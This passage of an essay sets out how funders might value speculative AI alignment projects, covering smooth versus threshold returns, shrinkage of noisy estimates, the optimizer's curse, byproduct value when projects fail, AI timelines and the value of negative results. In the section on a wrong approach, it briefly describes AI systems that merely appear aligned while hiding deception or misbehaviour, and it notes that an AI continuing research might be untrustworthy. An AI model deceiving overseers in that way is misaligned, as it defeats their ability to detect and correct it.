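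This matters for alignment because many people hold something like the polarised view, in which the problem is either very easy or close to hopeless. Forethought applied the model to the chance of a very good future, given that humanity survives, and found that this kind of uncertainty cut the expected gain from work by about 60%. The author guesses that the cut is smaller for work on survival itself, since events such as nuclear near misses are some evidence that the outcome isn't fixed. The model also assumes that effort has the same effect on the log-odds everywhere, which may not be true.

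If alignment is easy, partial progress adds little because things would have gone well without it. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, doesn't expect failure if the only task is to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this, arguing that governments and developers don't take the risk seriously enough to manage even an easy version. If that is right, a simple tool that careless developers will use could be worth a lot.

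Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the clearest advocate of smooth returns. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that the risk can fall a great deal without any single decisive act, and he finds Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds implausible. He expects AI systems to get better at research gradually, which would give people time to use weaker systems to help align stronger ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), he lists several "saving throws", such as the problem turning out to be easy, or people choosing not to build a dangerous system. A little success at one can make up for weakness in another, so a method could be useful even if it would never be enough by itself.

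In the same interview, Christiano makes a rough calculation with numbers he says are all made up. He guesses that failing to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation, that very good work could halve this loss, and that one extra person could do a thousandth of that work. This comes to 1 in 20,000, or about half a basis point if the lost value is treated as a probability of catastrophe. Dividing the benefit among a thousand people assumes the conclusion, since it makes sense only if each contribution adds some benefit or has a similar chance of being decisive.

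A related argument for smooth returns is that the world will get more than one chance. The researcher Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, partly because models improve slowly during training. If he is right, a method that works on this year's systems prevents some failures now and provides lessons for the next attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems weak enough to study safely will always differ critically from the first ones powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible.

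Carlsmith's toy model helps show what a limited method would need to be worth 9 points. He compares the most powerful AI a developer has built with the most powerful AI it could build safely, and the aim is to keep the first below the second. A limited method raises the safe level by some amount. This prevents a catastrophe if developers stop there, or if the next method arrives before they go further. If they go further without one, the limited method only delays the danger. The rung's value therefore depends on how much restraint developers show, which the project's team can't control.

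Even if returns are smooth, not every project is useful. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties because people choose the problems that are easiest to work on. An intermediate outcome needs a criterion strict enough to exclude such projects, for example a test on systems that actively try to evade the method.

The values of 9 and 2.5 in the running example assume fairly smooth returns. Suppose instead that the threshold view is right, and that a limited method and reusable byproducts are worth only a tenth as much, while full success is still worth 40. The total falls to about 2.2 points, at $4.6 million per point. An evaluator who gives the two views equal weight would get about 3.0 points, at $3.3 million per point, and a funder with a limit of $3 million per point would turn the project down.

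## How far to discount an uncertain estimate

Every value on the outcome ladder is a guess, and evaluators usually reduce guesses they distrust. They may call this a discount, but that word can mean three different things.

An uncertain estimate can be discounted in three ways. The first is to multiply the byproduct's value by the probability that it appears, so a tool that would be worth 5 points and has a 40% chance of being finished contributes 2 points. The second is to correct for noise, the random error in the estimate of 5 points. The third is to apply a preference for safer bets, such as choosing a certain 2 points over a coin flip between 0 and 5, although the coin flip is worth 2.5 on average.

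Only the probability and the noise correction belong in an expected value, because the average is wrong without them. A preference for safer bets affects how a funder acts on the average. If the funder applies that preference afterwards, another funder who is more willing to take risks can still use the same estimate. Some people doubt that this separation is enough. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to acting on an uncertain probability as if it were well established, even after making every adjustment.

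The noise correction applies even to a donor who doesn't mind risk. Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective donations, once wrote that symmetrical uncertainty counts against a project only if the donor is averse to risk. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed in the discussion of his GiveWell essay *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Exceptional projects are rare, so a very high estimate is more likely to come from an ordinary project and a lucky error than from an even better project and an unlucky one. This makes the expected value lower than the estimate.

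### Shrinkage

Shrinkage, the usual correction for noise, moves an estimate towards a prior expectation, and moves noisier estimates further. The prior is what the evaluator would expect before seeing the estimate, usually based on similar projects. Karnofsky takes an example from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would score about 4.0, and one with a hundred about 4.9.

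Research projects don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky assumes that both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions (bell curves). If *s* is the standard deviation of the true values around the prior and *e* is the standard deviation of the errors, then:

weight = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

adjusted value = weight × estimate + (1 − weight) × prior

Suppose an evaluator estimates that a project's tool is worth 9 points. Similar tools are worth 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 4. These figures are invented and separate from the running example. The estimate gets a weight of 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, so the adjusted value is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 points.

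| Spread of true values (*s*) | Spread of errors (*e*) | Weight | Adjusted value of an estimate of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.06 | 1.5 |

As titotal emphasises in *The best cause will disappoint you*, the weight depends only on the ratio between the spread of the estimation errors and the spread of the true values. Speculative projects therefore don't automatically deserve more shrinkage than ordinary ones. If their estimates are twice as noisy but their true values also vary twice as much, the weight is the same.

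Independent evidence raises the weight. If a second evaluator also arrived at 9 points, with separate errors of the same size, the weight would rise to a third and the adjusted value to 3.7. Both would barely change if the second evaluator had copied the first one's assumptions.

The prior also has to match the quantity it adjusts. If the 1 point is the average for tools that teams finished, the evaluator still has to multiply the 2.6 by the chance of finishing this one. If it is the average for all attempts, including those that produced no tool, multiplying by that chance would discount for failure twice.

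Shrinkage adjusts different estimates by different proportions, unlike the simpler method of multiplying every doubtful estimate by the same fraction. The estimate of 9 points shrinks to 2.6, or 29% of its original value. With the same prior and noise, an estimate of 2 points shrinks to 1.2, or 60%, and an estimate of zero rises to 0.8. Karnofsky criticises ad hoc multipliers because they have no clear relation to the noise, the strength of the prior or the distance between the prior and the estimate.

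His own model implies that a moonshot would become less attractive the more its supporters promised. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates a value of *X* with an error that is also about *X*, the adjusted value is *X* / (*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01.

That result relies on a prior that makes enormous values almost impossible. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates should be shrunk but replied that neither a normal nor a lognormal distribution was right for such extreme cases. Karnofsky still considered them reasonable approximations. A normal prior is doubtful for research because the returns to innovation are so skewed, and in the tool example it also implies that about 31% of tools do harm.

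The same formula works for lognormal values if the evaluator applies it to their logarithms. Suppose similar tools have a median value of 1 point and a σ of 1.5, and the errors have a σ of 3, so the weight is still 0.2. If an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, an estimate of 9 points raises the expected value only from 3.1 to 3.8. Most of the expected value comes from the small chance that this tool is an outlier, and a noisy estimate does little to confirm or rule that out.

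### Why the best-looking project disappoints

A funder usually compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, which makes an overestimate more likely even if no evaluator was biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Their illustration has three options that are all worth zero, and unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If the errors had a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the tool example, the project with the highest estimate out of 30 identical ones would appear about 8 points better than it was, so a project worth 1 point could easily appear to be worth 9.

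Real differences between projects reduce the problem, but less than Smith and Winkler reported before they corrected an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007). When the true values of the options are one error standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. At two standard deviations, the overestimate is 0.21, not 0.05.

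The curse is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. titotal simulated 15 well-evidenced and 15 speculative charities whose true effects came from the same distribution, but gave the speculative ones errors four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Choosing only among the well-evidenced charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall. Shrinking the estimates, with weights of 0.8 for the well-evidenced charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, led to choosing a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time and did better than either simple strategy.

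This doesn't show that funders should avoid speculative research, because the simulation assumes that speculative projects are no better on average than other projects and vary no more in their true effects. But a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for a similar warning that the top-ranked option can predictably be the wrong choice when the reliability of the assessments varies enough.

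Shrinking an estimate with the right prior corrects the curse, so no further deduction is needed for the number of alternatives. Suppose 30 tools have true values that vary as in the example, and evaluators estimate each with the same noise. The highest estimate averages about 10 points, and the tool behind it is worth about 2.8 on average, which is also what the formula gives for an estimate of 10.

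Selection also happens within a single estimate. An evaluator who thinks of 20 possible byproducts and lists the three that look most valuable has probably picked some of them because of errors in estimating their value. Shrinking only the project's total would hide this, since nobody would see how many candidates the evaluator dropped.

Estimators have good reason to shrink the inputs instead of the total. Adam Salisbury explains in GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that the organization finds it easier to judge whether one input is plausible than whether a final figure is. For example, a trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult income by 10%. No other study has replicated this, so GiveWell counts only 13% of the effect.

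Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism, proposed ranking programmes by a low percentile of their estimated cost-effectiveness, such as the 20th. Salisbury replies that this would over-correct, because GiveWell has already adjusted the inputs. Using a low percentile also combines a correction for noise with a preference for safer bets. If a funder applied the rule to a moonshot's possible outcomes, they would value the running example at zero, because it has a 45% chance of ending on one of the two rungs worth zero and the 20th percentile falls within that range.

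Still, careful inputs may not remove the whole effect. titotal suspects that GiveWell treats each programme in isolation and so may favour the more uncertain ones. In a comment on *The best cause will disappoint you*, someone from Coefficient Giving wrote that the curse is an issue there too.

### Setting vague byproducts to zero

Sometimes a byproduct is so vague that the evaluator has no estimate to shrink. A new concept might shape a field for decades or disappear within a year. The evaluator can count such byproducts as zero, as economists did with benefits they couldn't predict when they evaluated the particle physics laboratory CERN.

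Counting uncertain byproducts as zero protects funders from totals inflated by wishful thinking. Applicants can always think of another vague benefit, and nobody can prove that it won't appear. Karnofsky warns that if donors rely on estimated value alone, charities have every incentive to advertise large figures and keep quiet about the details. He also reports that the more GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

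Valuing a project's concepts at zero is also an estimate. If concepts from similar projects have been worth 0.5 points on average, the evaluator's estimate stays at 0.5 when there is no evidence about this project's concepts. Setting it to zero amounts to using a prior of zero and refusing to let any evidence change it.

The error also affects some projects more than others. In the running example, setting the "reusable byproducts only" rung to zero reduces the total from 3.9 points to 2.9. Suppose a second $10 million project is worth 3.4 points, all from a safety test that a developer has already agreed to use. The rule leaves this estimate unchanged and ranks that project above the moonshot, although the moonshot is worth more. A funder who followed the rule for years would move money from exploratory work to projects with predictable results, even where the exploratory work was better.

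GiveWell doesn't apply such a rule to its own charities. Salisbury presents a simplified model of bed nets in Uganda that includes a 38% upward adjustment for additional benefits and downsides. This figure is rough, since the middle half of its plausible range runs from 26% to 51%, but GiveWell evidently thinks it is closer to the truth than zero.

An estimate can still be too optimistic after its vague parts are removed. Crouch once defended a deworming charity by assuming that 26% of its spending achieved nothing. This raised the cost of preventing the loss of a year of healthy life from $3.40 to $4.60, which still looked excellent. Ord defended this as a lower bound on the charity's effectiveness, but that holds only if the original $3.40 is right and the other spending does no harm. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* later reported major problems in one of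 the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. In a moonshot, the value of full success may well be the noisiest number. If so, an evaluator who removes the byproducts but accepts that value at face value has discounted the wrong part of the estimate.

Evaluators can better guard against wishful applicants by giving every comparable project the same average value for vague byproducts and changing it only for evidence about a particular project. Applicants then gain nothing by inventing benefits, and exploratory projects still get credit for the benefits they usually have. If nobody knows the average, the evaluator can report the total with and without the vague entries. In the running example, the price would be about $2.6 million per point with them and $3.4 million without them, so the uncertainty would matter to a funder willing to pay at most $3 million per point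 but not to one willing to pay $4 million.

### What would justify a prior

If the estimate has a weight of 0.2 and the prior 0.8, adding a point to the prior raises the adjusted value by 0.8, four times as much as adding a point to the estimate. An evaluator who shrinks estimates this much therefore needs evidence for the prior at least as much as for the estimate.

BeerAdvocate could calculate its average, but Karnofsky points out that for a charity it isn't even clear whether to use the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of all charities. A speculative alignment project has the same problem. The most convincing comparison would be with every speculative project that one funder supported in a given period, each assessed some time after it ended. The list would have to include forgotten projects that left nothing behind.

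The evaluator also needs to know how much the true values vary, but the estimates vary because of both real differences and errors. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. Suppose the estimates for a group of projects have a standard deviation of 4.5, and comparisons between separate teams assessing the same projects suggest that the errors have a standard deviation of 4. The true values then have a standard deviation of about 2, because 4.5² − 4² is about 4. This calculation fails if the teams share an error, such as too much faith that developers will adopt new tools, because comparing their estimates won't reveal it.

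*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's approach is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such a method can learn about the prior from the whole group of projects while adjusting each estimate, but it can't show how much any project reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. Salisbury points out that even GiveWell, which has randomised trials, can't confirm that its 87% discount for deworming is right, because nobody observes the true effect.

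In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, a reader named Jonah argued for explicit calculation, because the true values of philanthropic projects may differ by many orders of magnitude and unaided judgement is often insensitive to such differences. But Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the essay, thought the adjustment was good for showing that a raw estimate was misleading and much harder to use in a precise calculation. Both points are reasons to calculate the adjusted value under several defensible priors. In the tool example, priors of 0, 1 and 3 points give adjusted values of 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2.

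In the running example, the evaluator has already shrunk the raw estimates to get the values and probabilities on the ladder. The total therefore stays at 3.9 points, because shrinking it again would count the same uncertainty twice.

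## Byproduct value in the worlds where the project fails

The outcome ladder gives 2.5 points to a project that fails but leaves something other people can use. Whatever made the project fail may also have changed what its byproducts are worth, so an evaluator who bases that figure on the average value of such tools, concepts and researchers could get it wrong.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, advanced AI arrives soon, the project has a 90% chance of failing, and its byproducts are worth 1 point. In the other, AI arrives late, the chance of failure is 50%, and the byproducts are worth 5 points because people have years to use them. (These figures are invented and separate from the running example.) Multiplying the average chance of failure, 70%, by the average value, 3 points, gives 2.1 points. The correct answer is the average of 0.9 × 1 and 0.5 × 5, which is 1.7 points.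 Multiplying the averages gives too much because failure is more likely in the world where the byproducts are worth less.

### Dependence and covariance

This is an example of dependence, a link between two uncertain quantities that makes the average of their product differ from the product of their averages. The difference is the covariance:

E[*X* × *Y*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The expected value (E) of a product equals the product of the expected values plus the covariance. The covariance is positive if *X* and *Y* tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Here, *X* is 1 if the project fails and 0 if it doesn't, and *Y* is what the byproducts would be worth. In the example with two worlds, the covariance is 1.7 − 2.1 = −0.4.

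Multiplying the chance of failure by the average value of the byproducts is correct only when the covariance between failure and byproduct value is zero. Independence guarantees zero covariance, and Rethink Priorities' 2023 model assumes it. Nobody has the data to measure the covariance for alignment research, but an evaluator doesn't need it if they multiply the chance of failure by the average value of the byproducts *given that failure*. This gives the same answer as correcting for the covariance. The evaluator can then consider a more concrete question, which is what somebody could still do with the byproducts after the project failed in a particular way.

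### Why projects fail

| Reason for failure | Tools | Concepts | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrived first | Valuable only if developers can use them at once | May guide AI systems that continue the research | Have little time for new work |
| The approach was wrong, but time remains | General tools keep their value, specialised ones lose it | May help others state the problem | Can move to other approaches |
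| Another approach solved the problem | Mostly redundant | Mostly redundant | Can help apply the solution or work on other risks |
| The team executed badly | Often unreliable | May still be sound | Have learned less than planned |

#### Advanced AI arrived first

If advanced AI arrives before the project finishes, developers may have no time to adopt the project's tools, and its researchers may have no time to start anything else. The project's concepts could still be useful. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to AI systems able to continue it. The better people understand the agenda, the better they can direct those systems. Without an agenda, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The argument mainly concerns theory that people alone would need decades to make practical.

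Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much this is worth. One accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. The same commenter warned that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas. Another thought that AI systems would continue an agenda only if the leaders of AI companies respected it. Someone replied that outside researchers could do the work with publicly available models, but others doubted that companies would keep selling access to their best models. The AI doing the research might also be untrustworthy.

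A finished tool could be worth more than usual if AI arrives soon, because few other people will have had time to build one. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, modelled this by comparing safety work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The model assumes that an extra unit of work matters less the more resources a problem receives in total. His colleagues' median estimates were that the later problem would receive 10 times the resources and that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the earlier problem. Together, these make a unit of work 15 times as valuable if AI arrives soon. They also estimated that early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, which reduces the overall advantage of working on the earlier problem to a factor of about 3.

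An evaluator who has already assigned a probability to "advanced AI arrived first" should use the 15, because using the 3 would discount for that probability twice. But 15 is the product of two medians, each from only five guesses, and the guesses about resources alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which early work attracts more work later, and with the probabilities removed, that model gives the earlier problem an advantage of only 3.

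Both models apply only to work that arrives in time to help. In the last months before a dangerous system is ready, a test that developers can already run might be worth far more than 2.5 points, but one that still needs a year of development might be worth nothing. The running example uses a value of 0.5 points for this case, on the assumption that most of the byproducts are unfinished or slow to adopt.

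#### The approach was wrong, but time remains

If a project fails with time remaining, its byproducts have longer to be useful, but they may have been designed for the wrong problem. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this nearsightedness. Early research may address the wrong risk or use the wrong method, mainstream researchers may end up doing the same work anyway, or later tools may make the work much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later. He was writing when surveys of experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, so the penalty should be smaller if the danger is closer.

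Ord expects general-purpose resources such as money, influence and advocates to hold their value better, since people can redirect them. Researchers are fairly general-purpose too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) notes that even work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can move to other problems if AI takes longer. Software that only checks proofs for the abandoned method becomes useless, but a researcher who learned to run careful experiments on language models can use that skill on the next approach.

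A byproduct can also do harm if the approach failed because alignment is harder than people thought. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks possible worlds by what technique would be enough to align a transformative AI system. At level 1, ordinary training works without special precautions. At level 6, developers need to inspect the system's internal processes for signs of deception, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. A technique that isn't enough for the actual level can still make a system look aligned. Work on such a technique at best takes effort away from something better, and at worst makes AI more capable while hiding its misbehaviour.

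Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a project's byproduct is a tool worth 5 points if alignment is easy and −1 if it is hard. The tool's expected value is 2 points. If the project's approach would work half the time in the easy world and never in the hard one, failure raises the chance of the hard world to two-thirds, and the tool's expected value drops to 1 point. The drop is much smaller for a moonshot, which would probably fail even in the easy world. If the approach would work only 10% of the time there, failure raises the chance of the hard world to about 53%, and the tool is worth about 1.8 points. Learning only that a moonshot failed should therefore change an evaluator's estimate of its byproducts very little, and the evaluator needs to know why it failed.

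The follow-up essay *How difficult is AI alignment* argues that an insufficient technique can still be worth developing if nobody else would develop it, or if researchers need to master it before they can build a stronger one. If companies would perfect the technique anyway to make their products more useful, the main effect of working on it could be to hide failures. An evaluator who wants to count such a technique as a byproduct should therefore be able to say what it leads to, or why nobody else would have built it.

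#### Another approach solved the problem

If another team solves the problem, little risk remains for the project's byproducts to remove. The project's researchers might help developers apply the solution, or move to other dangers such as people misusing AI. The estimate in the running example includes 0.25 points for this.

That figure assumes the project did not contribute to the other team's success. Suppose instead that the other team's solution removed 40 points of risk, and that there is a 10% chance the team would have failed without the project's tool. The tool is then worth 4 points. The evaluator should count these points only if they can say how the other team would use the tool, since almost any project can claim to have influenced the team that eventually succeeds.

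#### The team executed badly

When a project fails because it was badly run, the failure is little evidence about the outside world. Advanced AI hasn't necessarily arrived, the approach might still work, and other groups may still need tools. Good byproducts would therefore be worth about as much as usual, but a team that can't run its experiments properly is unlikely to produce many. Its software may be unreliable and its junior researchers may have learned bad habits, though a good concept can still be useful even if the team applied it poorly. In the running example, these projects end on the two lowest rungs of the ladder, so they don't affect the value of the "reusable byproducts only" rung.

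### Correcting the running example

The other three reasons account for the 40% chance of ending on the "reusable byproducts only" rung.

| Reason (illustrative figures) | Probability | Value in points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of time | 16% | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Wrong approach, time remains | 16% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Solved by others | 8% | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Whole rung | 40% | 1.25 on average | 0.50 |

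The rung's contribution falls from 1.0 point to 0.5, and the project's total from 3.9 to 3.4, because the original 2.5 points is right for only one of the three cases.

If 2.5 is the average value of such byproducts across every possible outcome, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = −0.5 points. The evaluator can also use these figures to check the 2.5. Since the average on this rung is only 1.25, equally good byproducts would have to be worth about 3.3 points in the other 60% of cases to bring the overall average up to 2.5. If the evaluator doesn't believe that, then 2.5 isn't a true average, and is probably the value when things go fairly well.

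The correction raises the price from about $2.6 million to $2.9 million per point. A funder with a limit of $3 million per point would still support the project.

A point also measures only the change in the probability of catastrophe, not how good the future would be without one. Forethought estimates that preventing an AI takeover is worth roughly 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On that view, 0.08 points slightly overstates the value of the out-of-time byproducts. The estimate is fragile, since Forethought says it could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

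### When failure makes byproducts more valuable

The covariance between a project's failure and the value of its byproducts can also be positive. If the difficulty that made the project fail has also stopped everyone else, a good dataset or a sharper statement of the problem may be one of the few things the field has to work with. It would have many substitutes in a field full of promising approaches.

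If byproducts are worth 6.5 points where time remains and others are stuck, that case contributes 0.16 × 6.5 = 1.04 points. The whole rung rises to 1.14, slightly above the original 1.0, and the project's total is about 4.0 points, or $2.5 million per point. With an overall average of 2.5 points, the covariance is +0.14. The covariance is positive only if the value in this case is above about 5.6 points, because it has to offset the low values in the other two cases.

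An evaluator needs a reason for a figure that high. If other groups are stuck, a new tool is scarce, but they may be stuck because the problem is too hard for the tool to help. A convincing case would name a group whose work has stopped because it lacks something the project is likely to produce. Without such a case, the running example keeps the 2.5 points and the lower total of 3.4.

### How likely is it that time runs out?

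The 16% for "out of time" depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasts differ by more than twenty years. Near the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as they now infer at less than 4%.

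Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual work, in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Other forecasts are much later. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in spring 2026 whose median date for AGI was 2050 (Lee, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, 2026).

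Some of this spread comes from forecasting different events, but people also disagree about the evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little, especially superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting. This is a reason to doubt the latest dates. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts project, and that the gap is growing. Both could be right if AI has improved faster than most people expected but still struggles with messy work.

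The "out of time" share depends on the project's timeline as well as on these forecasts. If the project takes three years and developers need another two to adopt its tools, it must start about five years before advanced AI arrives. An evaluator who expects advanced AI in 2027 would put nearly the whole rung under "out of time", while one who expects it in 2050 would put almost none of it there.

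In the running example, "out of time" makes up 40% of the rung. If it made up 20%, with the other two reasons in the same proportion to each other, the project's total would be 3.5 points. At 80%, the total would be 3.2 points and the price would be $3.1 million per point. The funder with a limit of $3 million per point would turn the project down once the "out of time" share passed about 53%.

Earlier AI would also leave less time to reach the main goal. If it halved the 5% chance of full success, the project's expected value would fall by about 1.0 point, twice the total correction to the value of its byproducts. An evaluator who changes the expected date of advanced AI therefore has to revise the estimates for every outcome on the ladder.

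## What it is worth to learn that an approach does not work

The running example's estimate of 3.4 points does not yet include any value for the 20% chance of a documented negative result. The value of that result depends on the later decisions it changes, such as a funder's choice to stop paying for an approach that can't work.

### Decisions that a result could change

The value of information is the expected gain from making a later decision with a piece of knowledge instead of without it:

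value of information = expected outcome of the best choice with the result − expected outcome of the best choice without it

Suppose, for illustration, that a funder plans to spend more money on the same approach after the moonshot ends. The money would achieve 2.5 points if the approach is sound and nothing if it isn't, or 1.5 points if spent elsewhere. The funder thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the approach is sound, so continuing is worth about 1.67 points, more than the 1.5 points available elsewhere. A perfectly reliable test would let the funder continue if the approach is sound and switch if it isn't, for an average of 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1.5, or about 2.17 points. The test is therefore worth 0.5 points, the difference between 2.17 and 1.67.

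If the money had no better use, the test would be worth nothing, because the funder could do nothing about bad news. Bad news would also be worth nothing if the funder already thought the approach had only a 20% chance of being sound, because they would choose the alternative anyway. Only good news could change the plan. This is true of many moonshots, since few people expect them to work. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, make a similar point about journals. If the public would not adopt a policy by default, the results worth publishing are the positive ones, which move people away from the default. They add that precise null results can still deserve publication because of their effect on future studies. A failed moonshot that doesn't change what gets funded might likewise help a researcher decide what to try next.

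Health agencies already use this way of thinking. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, report that the body that assesses treatments for the UK's health service has used it for over a decade. A study's value depends on how far it reduces errors in later decisions, and can be close to zero. The forum post *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* finds that a donor choosing among GiveWell's charities would gain very little from learning the true cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. Presumably only a very surprising figure would change the donor's choice.

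In 2025, GiveWell made 18 grants, totalling about $39 million, specifically to improve its later funding decisions. Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* shows how GiveWell values a trial. In his example, a $2 million study has a 30% chance of revealing a programme 11 times as cost-effective as cash, when the money would otherwise go to one that is 10 times as cost-effective. The improvement is only a tenth, but it would apply to $10 million a year for ten years. With future benefits discounted, the study is 12 times as cost-effective as cash, which is better than funding either programme directly.

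Brown also gives a real example of a negative result. GiveWell contributed $250,000 to a trial of No Lean Season, a programme that encouraged seasonal migration for work. The trial found no effect on migration in 2017 and an increase of 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22 to 40 points in earlier trials. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below GiveWell's threshold. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have directed $5 million a year to the programme.

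The benefit of moving the $5 million a year is only the extra good it does elsewhere, because the original programme would still have done some good. If the trial cut the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness from 10 times that of cash to 5 (hypothetical figures), moving the money to another programme rated at 10 would do as much extra good each year as $25 million in cash. GiveWell could act on the trial because it had an estimate to revise and a threshold to compare it with, but an alignment funder may have neither.

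### Proofs, experiments and teams that stopped

People describe very different events as showing that an approach doesn't work. A mathematician may prove that no design of a certain kind can succeed, an experiment may test a method and find no effect, or a team may simply give up. Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that each should cause:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the approach is sound / chance of the result if it is unsound)

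The funder believes the approach has a two-thirds chance of being sound, which is odds of 2 to 1. If a sound approach would fail an experiment 10% of the time and an unsound one 80% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by 1/8. The new odds are 1 to 4, so the chance that the approach is sound falls to 20%.

| Negative result (illustrative figures) | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | Belief in the approach (67% before) | Belief in a similar approach (50% before) | Points gained by moving the money |
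|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of impossibility | 0.2% | 10% | 4% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Well-powered experiment | 10% | 80% | 20% | 36% | 1.0 |
| A team stopped | 80% | 90% | 64% | 49% | −0.1 |

The last column follows from the funder's options. A funder gains 1.5 points by leaving an unsound approach and loses 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0 point by leaving a sound one. Moving the money therefore raises expected value only if the chance that the approach is sound is below 60%.

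A proof that the approach fails is strong evidence because it would hardly ever appear if the approach were sound. Both probabilities in the table are low because proofs are rare, but the size of the update depends only on their ratio. The probability that the approach works stays above zero because the proof may contain a mistake or assume something that isn't true of real AI systems. For example, a proof about agents with a fixed utility function may not apply to a language model that has none.

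An experiment is well powered if it is large and precise enough that it would probably find an effect worth having. *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics* (Abadie 2020) shows that failing to find a statistically significant effect can be highly informative, especially with large datasets, and is often more informative than finding one. But many published claims of no effect have weaker support. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* re-examined 135 such claims from 81 articles in top journals using equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to treat as zero. Between 36% and 63% of the underlying estimates failed even lenient versions of these tests.

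A small alignment experiment could easily have the same weakness. If a sound approach would fail the experiment 70% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time, a failure lowers the funder's confidence that the approach is sound only from 67% to 61%, and the funder should keep paying.

A funder learns even less when a team stops. Most moonshots fail whether or not the approach is sound, and teams also stop because money runs out or a key person leaves. In the table, a funder who abandoned the approach because a team stopped would lose 0.1 points on average. A record of what the team tried, and what happened each time, can make the evidence more like that from an experiment. This is why the ladder requires a published account of which approach failed and why.

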